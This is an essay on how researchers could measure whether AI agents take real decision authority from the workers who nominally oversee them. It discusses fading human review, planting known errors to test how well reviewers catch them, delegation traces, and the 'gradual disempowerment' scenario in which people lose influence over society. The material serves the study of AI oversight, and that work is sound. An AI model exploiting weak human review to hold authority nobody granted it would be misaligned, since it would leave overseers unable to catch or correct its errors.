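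As a *manager*, the system directs the work, and following it becomes the expected course even if nothing else is forbidden. A recruiting director said that his team usually adopted the system's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Because anyone who rejects a recommendation has to justify the choice to colleagues, most people will probably follow it over time, even if the official procedure leaves the choice to them.

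An office manager's agent could gain this power without any new permissions. Suppose her employer starts asking her for a written reason whenever she rejects the hall the agent proposes. The agent's choice is now the default, although she still makes the booking and is still responsible for problems such as the steps at the entrance.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu use the term *accountability-authority asymmetry* for situations in which workers remain accountable for outcomes although some or all of the authority has moved to the system. Social workers who sign AI-drafted notes are in a similar position, except that they can at least rewrite the text.

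There is a case for following the system's schedule by default, because a system that coordinates many people can't work if each of them treats its output as a suggestion. A supply-chain analyst complained that when some workers ignored the schedule, it "breaks everything for everyone else". Workers, though, often complained that they couldn't see the reasons behind the schedule. A crew member at a restaurant or café chain wanted to know why the same colleague always got the same station. Such questions were easier to ask when there was a human manager.

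Each role in the study corresponds to one line of work, so the differences between roles may come partly from differences between medicine, banking and management, as the researchers acknowledge. They also interviewed only workers, so the study doesn't include the banks' reasons for giving staff so little information.

### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel tasks averaged 2.40, communication 2.37, work 1.96 and emotional support 1.51. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 25% of answers about communication and 11% about work.

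They also trusted an AI agent working alone less than a human worker or a person and an AI working together. The average ratings were 3.02, 3.41 and 3.43 respectively on a five-point scale. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier survey covering 844 work tasks, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with agents. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

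In written answers, some people wanted the agent to act and then wait for their approval. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and make it a central theme, but only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule. Many people may have taken that right for granted, because the question was about how the AI should do the task. Even so, the answers are weak evidence that most people insist on the final say.

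The developers' joint planning is close to the partnership that people say they want, but their reviews are further from it. In the laboratory, every participant had the final say over every task, but they still approved a faulty solution in most of the cases with a silent defect. People who ask only to approve an agent's work may therefore have very little control over it.

This comparison is indirect because most of the survey's respondents were not the kind of people in the other studies, and they were judging imaginary systems that could do the whole task. Preferences may also change with use. People who had already used AI for a task wanted AI to do slightly more of that task, by 0.16 points, but it isn't clear whether using AI persuaded them or keener people tried it first.

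### What months in one workplace would add

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it, because they tire of approving requests and stop reading them, and because they lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. The argument draws heavily on research into earlier kinds of automation and on newer studies, including the developer interview study, which Passi also co-wrote. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but an hour's interview or a single laboratory session is too short to show a skill fading.

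None of these studies followed people through months of supervising agents in their own jobs. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention field observations by Huang and colleagues, who found that experienced developers steered and edited an agent's work instead of accepting its first attempt. Those observations are closer to ethnography, and longer fieldwork could show whether developers keep steering over time.

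A fieldworker could join one team for six months and have its members save their agents' session records. Each week she would pick a few tasks and, on the day each was finished, ask what the person had checked and why. She could compare the answers with the record, the screen and any faults found later. Waiting until the end of the month to ask would be a mistake, because people recalled little unprompted when Mittal and colleagues asked them.

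Confidentiality would be the main obstacle, as it was for the interviews. A company's own researchers can get access more easily, but they work for an employer that may sell agents or have spent heavily on them. People may also review more carefully while a fieldworker is in the room. The session records could include the weeks before she arrived, which would help show whether this happens.

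## Can these methods show who makes the consequential decisions?

Together, these methods could show who decides within one organisation, if it makes the same kind of decision many times and lets researchers test its staff. Each method alone misses part of how a decision is made. None of the studies described so far followed one kind of decision from before an agent was introduced until long after. It is much less certain that anyone could measure a shift of power spread across thousands of organisations.

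### The steps of a decision

"Who decided?" can have several answers, because a decision has several parts. Suppose an employer cuts the hours of a cleaner who receives housing benefit. Her case goes through seven steps:

1. *Raising the matter.* Someone notices that her pay has fallen and that there is something to decide.
2. *Gathering facts.* Someone collects her payslips and her rent agreement.
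3. *Listing options.* The office could raise her benefit, ask for more documents or offer a one-off hardship payment.
4. *Choosing.* Someone settles on one of these.
5. *Approving.* An officer signs the decision off.
6. *Carrying out.* The office changes the payment and sends her a letter.
7. *Answering for it.* If she appeals, someone has to justify the decision.

Even if an agent did everything except approve the decision and answer for it, the officer would still be the decision-maker on paper. An agent can influence a decision well before anyone makes it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, also divides decisions into stages, and treats an agent as having some authority once it interprets information and ranks it by importance. If the agent ranks the cleaner's case as low priority, nobody may look at it before her rent is due.

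In 1997 the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies the distinction to workplaces with AI. It suggests that the AI may have better information while the worker has the contextual judgement, and it places real authority with the worker. But the worker has real authority only if she uses her judgement. When an officer approves an agent's draft without opening the file, the agent probably has real authority over the decision, even though the officer has formal authority.

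The table rates how well each method covers the seven steps, judging by what the studies managed to observe.

| Method | Covers well | Covers partly | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with personas or simulated users | Listing options | Gathering facts, choosing, carrying out | Raising the matter, approving, answering for it |
| Chat log | Listing options | Raising the matter, gathering facts, choosing | Approving, carrying out, answering for it |
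| Agent log | Gathering facts, carrying out | Raising the matter, listing options, choosing, approving | Answering for it |
| Interviews | Answering for it | Raising the matter, gathering facts, listing options, choosing, approving | Carrying out, if an agent does it |
| Fieldwork | Raising the matter, answering for it | Gathering facts, listing options, choosing, approving | Carrying out, if an agent does it |

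An auditor supplies the question, so she can't learn who would have raised it. She can learn which options a model offers and, with a mock booking or payment system, what an agent would do. Logs record the machine's part of the work in detail but little of the person's. Interviews are the best way to find out who is accountable for a decision. When Lee and colleagues compared doctors, bankers and managers, they asked who issued the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong. They could have learned most of this only from the people involved.

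None of these methods shows well who makes the consequential decisions, and more recording wouldn't solve the problem. A person has real authority over a decision if the outcome would have been different if she had judged differently. To find that out, researchers have to change something and see whether she responds.

### A benefits office with an agent

Suppose a benefits office has an agent that drafts 1,000 decisions a month. An officer reviews each draft, changes it if necessary, and approves it or sends it back. The office compares the agent's first month with its twelfth.

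| Measure | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that officers sign off | 95% | 95% |
| Share of drafts that officers change | 12% | 2% |
| Average review time per draft | 6 minutes | 40 seconds |

The steady sign-off rate doesn't show who decides. Officers could sign off 95% of drafts because they studied every file and the drafts were good, or because they approved drafts without reading them and sent back only those with a missing document. Sign-off records formal authority, which the officers had in both months.

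The fall in changes is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. Suppose that officers change only drafts that are wrong, and that in month 1 the agent made 133 errors, of which they corrected 120, or 90%. In month 12 they made 20 changes. That could have happened in either of these ways:

- *Better drafts.* The agent now makes only 22 errors, and the officers still correct about 90% of them. Two wrong decisions go out.
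- *Weaker checking.* The agent still makes 133 errors, and the officers correct 15% of them. The office issues 113 wrong decisions.

The company that sold the agent and a union that opposes it could cite the same table.

Review times are also ambiguous evidence. Mitchell and colleagues list two warning signs: review times that drop while approval rates stay constant, and review times that don't rise when the work gets more complex. But good drafts are quicker to check, and an average can hide a sensible division of effort. If officers spend 10 seconds on each of 900 simple renewals and just over five minutes on each of 100 difficult claims, the average is 40 seconds. The office should therefore look at difficult claims separately. If reading a disputed claim properly takes at least three minutes and officers spend 40 seconds on it, they aren't checking it properly, however good the drafts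 have become.

### Planting errors

Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting drafts with errors they know about, which Mitchell and colleagues call *canaries*. Dissanayake and colleagues used the same idea in the laboratory when they gave programmers faulty code that passed its tests. In the benefits office it would work like this:

1. Each month, researchers take 40 closed claims, change the personal details and put one known error in each draft, such as counting a claimant's wages twice.
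2. They mix these drafts with the real ones.
3. They count how many of the planted errors the officers correct.
4. They remove the planted drafts before the office pays anyone.

If officers catch 36 of the 40 (90%) in both months, the drafts have improved. If they catch 36 in month 1 and only 6 (15%) in month 12, the checking has weakened. The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many errors the real drafts contain:

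errors ≈ changes to real drafts / catch rate

In month 12 the estimate is 20 / 0.9, or about 22, if the officers are still careful, and 20 / 0.15, or about 133, if they are not. Both explanations can also be partly true, and the estimate would show that too.

Forty planted drafts are enough to tell 90% from 15%, but not to detect a small decline. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 196 drafts per period, or about five months' supply, by the formula a chatbot auditor uses to plan her runs.

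*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking the catch rate over time and comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often it is wrong. Reviewers who never overrule a machine known to make mistakes aren't checking its work. An officer who can no longer work out a claim herself can't check one, so the paper also recommends measuring how many planted errors people catch unaided.

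The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. If officers are good at spotting arithmetic slips but the agent usually misreads medical letters, planting arithmetic slips will make the catch rate look too high. Researchers could copy errors found through successful appeals, although these include only the errors that a claimant noticed. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are judged by it. Officers whose appraisals depended on the catch rate would start looking for planted drafts. Reporting only a rate for the whole office would reduce this problem.

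A planted error tests whether officers correct a bad draft, but not whether a draft influences them when several decisions would be defensible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which people who saw a score anchored on it and became no more accurate, and it recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see a recommendation. Officers could decide 100 claims from the files alone and then look at the agent's drafts. If their decisions differ from the drafts in 13 cases, but in ordinary review they change only 2 drafts in 100, the drafts are probably influencing their decisions. The comparison doesn't show which decisions are right in the 13 cases.

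Even then, the authority the officers lost may not have gone to the agent. If a manager told officers to clear 90 drafts an hour, their reviews would also take 40 seconds each. *From Automation to Augmentation* treats as a separate question whether organisations let workers exercise real authority alongside AI or centralise decisions in management. An office's logs would look much the same in both cases, so researchers would have to ask the officers about their targets.

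### Enacted delegation traces

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, October 2026) proposes recording a whole review, not only the click that signs it off. It calls this record an *enacted delegation trace*, meaning the observable way a person and an AI system divide up a task as they do it.

The idea came from an experiment that measured only intentions. At the Politecnico di Milano, 56 people, most of them computing students, each watched seven short videos. For each one, they answered a question about the order of events, saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and chose what they would do on a similar future task. In 59% of the 392 trials they said they would use the AI and check its work, in 29% they would reject its help, and in 12% they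 would delegate fully.

People were willing to hand over more when they trusted the system more. When a participant's trust rating was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But even when participants gave one of the top two trust ratings, they still chose to check or reject the AI 79% of the time. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation also rose by about 22% with each successive task, although trust showed no such trend. That would roughly triple the odds over a session of seven tasks, which took about 15 minutes. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 45% per task, and Chiatti and colleagues can't tell whether people were growing comfortable or tired. The choices were also hypothetical, since participants didn't hand over any work.

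The proposal is to watch people hand over real parts of a task. For one task, t, the trace is

Dₜ = ⟨sₜ, oₜ, rₜ⟩

Here the *scope*, sₜ, is how much of the task the person gives the AI and how central that part is. The *oversight*, oₜ, is the checking she does, such as opening the evidence, revising the AI's work or redoing it. The *recovery*, rₜ, is whether she notices a problem, interrupts the AI or reverses what it did, and takes back control. Researchers would fill in all three from a log of ordinary actions, so each is a description rather than a single score.

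Chiatti and colleagues record the circumstances separately, as

xₜ = ⟨τₜ, γₜ, πₜ⟩

where τₜ is time pressure, γₜ is how competent the person thinks the AI is, and πₜ is how much she thinks is at stake. They expect the trace to depend on these and on other factors, such as how reliable the AI is. This separation is useful because an officer with a queue outside her door may check less without trusting the agent any more than she did before.

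Suppose two officers sign off the same kind of claim. One gives the agent the whole claim, opens the payslips, sees that the agent has counted the wages twice and corrects the total. The other gives it only the arithmetic and accepts the answer without reading it. An approval log would show two identical sign-offs, or make the second officer look more cautious because she delegated less. The traces would show that only the first officer checked anything. Chiatti and colleagues likewise say that broad delegation with timely recovery may be better oversight than narrow delegation with no real inspection.

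Nobody has yet built or validated such a system. The first study they plan would have students answer questions about recorded lessons for points, which is some way from deciding whether a cleaner can pay her rent. The trace also leaves several things out:

- It can record that an officer opened a payslip, but not whether she understood it. In five of the programming tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues studied, people checked a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the error. A trace would probably count that as oversight, although it was not effective oversight.
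- It starts when the task starts. A claim that the agent never raised has no trace, and neither does the manager's decision about which claims the agent handles.
- It ends when the task ends, so it doesn't cover the appeal or who has to answer for the mistake.
- It describes one person's work on one task. To show a shift, researchers would need a rule for combining thousands of traces, such as the monthly share of claims in which an officer delegated everything and inspected nothing.

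### What evidence of a shift would need

Tracking usage figures over time isn't enough to show who makes the consequential decisions. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, Anthropic's September 2025 report on how people use Claude found that automation was increasingly common, with more users trusting Claude to complete entire tasks. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that augmentation, in which people work on a task together with Claude, had risen to just over half of conversations in its consumer product, while automation still dominated use through the API. People may have taken back some control, but a change in the users, their tasks or the product could also have reversed the trend without anyone changing their habits.

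To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same kind of decision before and after the agent arrived and note each change of model, since a supplier can replace one without notice. They would need to start early. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go undetected until people have given up their authority, and suggests long-running studies to detect them sooner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that reviewers' scrutiny can fade long before any failure gets through. An office that starts measuring only after a scandal will have no record of how carefully its officers used to read.

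The definition of "consequential" has to stay the same over time. Suppose the benefits office counts 300 of its 1,000 monthly decisions as consequential because each changes a household's income by more than £50 a week, and officers decide all 300. A year later, the agent settles 200 of these without review, and the office now calls them routine. The office can truthfully report that people still make 100% of its consequential decisions, although they make only a third by the original definition.

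A definition that recognises only a complete handover would also miss most of a gradual change. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* made a similar criticism of a risk report by Anthropic. METR thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

Researchers also need a comparison group, because officers' work changes for reasons unrelated to agents. Suppose the catch rate for planted errors falls from 90% to 60% in the office with the agent. In a similar office, where junior staff still write the drafts, it falls from 90% to 80% because rents have risen and claims have piled up. The agent then probably accounts for about 20 points of the 30-point drop. A government could create such a comparison with little extra work by introducing an agent in some offices a year before others, ideally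 choosing the early offices at random.

Finally, the researchers need access that doesn't depend on the company selling the agent. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads is a rare measurement of one organisation over time, but Anthropic did the measuring. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's view that other developers could reproduce the measure and have third parties validate it. Outside reviewers do find weaknesses. For example, METR's review of the risk report pointed to METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

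In the benefits office, independent auditors would need the full agent logs, the case files, the results of appeals and permission to plant errors. The supplier could provide only the logs. The office's managers control the rest, and they aren't neutral either if they chose the agent and promised savings from it.

### One organisation at a time

In an office that agreed to all this, the agent's log would show which facts it gathered, and planted errors would show whether officers checked its work. A persona audit could test whether the agent treated identical claims differently under different names. A fieldworker would notice the claimants who gave up before anyone opened a case, and interviews would reveal who had to face the people whose claims failed. Contradictions between the methods would also be useful. If officers said they read every file but the log showed ten seconds per file,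 researchers could ask them about the discrepancy.

Parts of this already exist. Colorado's labour department, for example, let researchers run a blind comparison on closed claims. In principle, a department could do the same with planted errors every few months.

Planting errors works best for decisions that an office makes thousands of times and that usually have a right answer. A ministry sets its school absence policy perhaps once in five years, too rarely for anyone to calculate a catch rate, yet that policy affects more people than any single benefit claim. Researchers also need an office's consent to plant errors, and the offices most willing to give it probably have the least to fear from the result.

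### Power spread across many organisations

Some researchers think the most important shift wouldn't appear in any single organisation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose most of their influence over society without any AI system seizing power, and even if each system did what its owner asked. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. People also influence these systems without trying, because the systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work, for example, has more reason to educate and listen to them than one funded by oil revenue.

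If AI systems do most of the work, this dependence weakens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to faster competitors, and states that rely on human officials fear falling behind other states. Citizens could ask the state to protect their incomes, but this would make them more dependent on the state, which would already need them less. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people might still vote and hold sovereignty in name while the important decisions no longer depended on them. The loss would be harder to notice in a milder version of this future, where the economy grows and people live well.

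A study of one site would miss much of this shift. Imagine 100 lenders of equal size. People decide on loans at 50 of them, and agents decide at the other 50. No lender changes its practice, but the automated ones are cheaper and grow until they make 80% of all loans. The share of loans decided by agents has then risen from 50% to 80%, though a researcher inside any one firm would have found no change. Analysts who study people's habits treat a changing mix of users as a source of error, but in this example the changing mix of firms accounts for the whole shift.

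A study can also find nothing wrong at a site where power has shifted. Kulveit and colleagues count officials' discretion among the things that tie a state to its people, because officials interpret rules and can refuse orders. The child welfare caseworkers who raised children's scores to keep placements going were using this discretion. An agent that scored every child accurately would end the practice. A test with planted errors would find no problem because the scores would be correct, but control over the payments would have passed from the caseworkers to whoever wrote the formula. A good ethnographer could discover this at one agency but could not establish that it had happened at every agency in the country.

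Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring whole systems. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. Estimating that last fraction still requires studies of single organisations, because it depends on knowing, firm by firm, whether the people who sign off on decisions have any real say in them.

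A national statistics office could combine the two approaches, much as it estimates employment. It would study a fresh sample of organisations each year using one fixed definition, and give more weight to those that make more decisions. In the lending example, this survey would detect the rise from 50% to 80%. It wouldn't capture how lenders' profits then influenced the law, a kind of spillover between systems that Kulveit and colleagues list as something to track separately. Counting decisions also doesn't distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to do so.

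Sharma and colleagues, whose study of Claude conversations shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how effects on individuals might lead to effects on society. They expect that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams are situationally disempowered, so that their work no longer reflects their values, and the teams still outperform everyone else, more of the important work will drift away from what people value. Testing this would require tracking the teams' work and market share for years.

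Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements, and they don't show that people's influence has already fallen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in their scenario and a related one, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People may also resist, for example by passing laws that reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect such laws to help only for a while, because firms will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them.

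If lenders that keep people in charge of loans hold on to their customers year after year, the competitive pressure is weaker than the argument requires. Researchers could start collecting that evidence now, because they need only each lender's market share and an honest account of who decides its loans. Prosperity wouldn't refute the argument, since the milder version predicts it.
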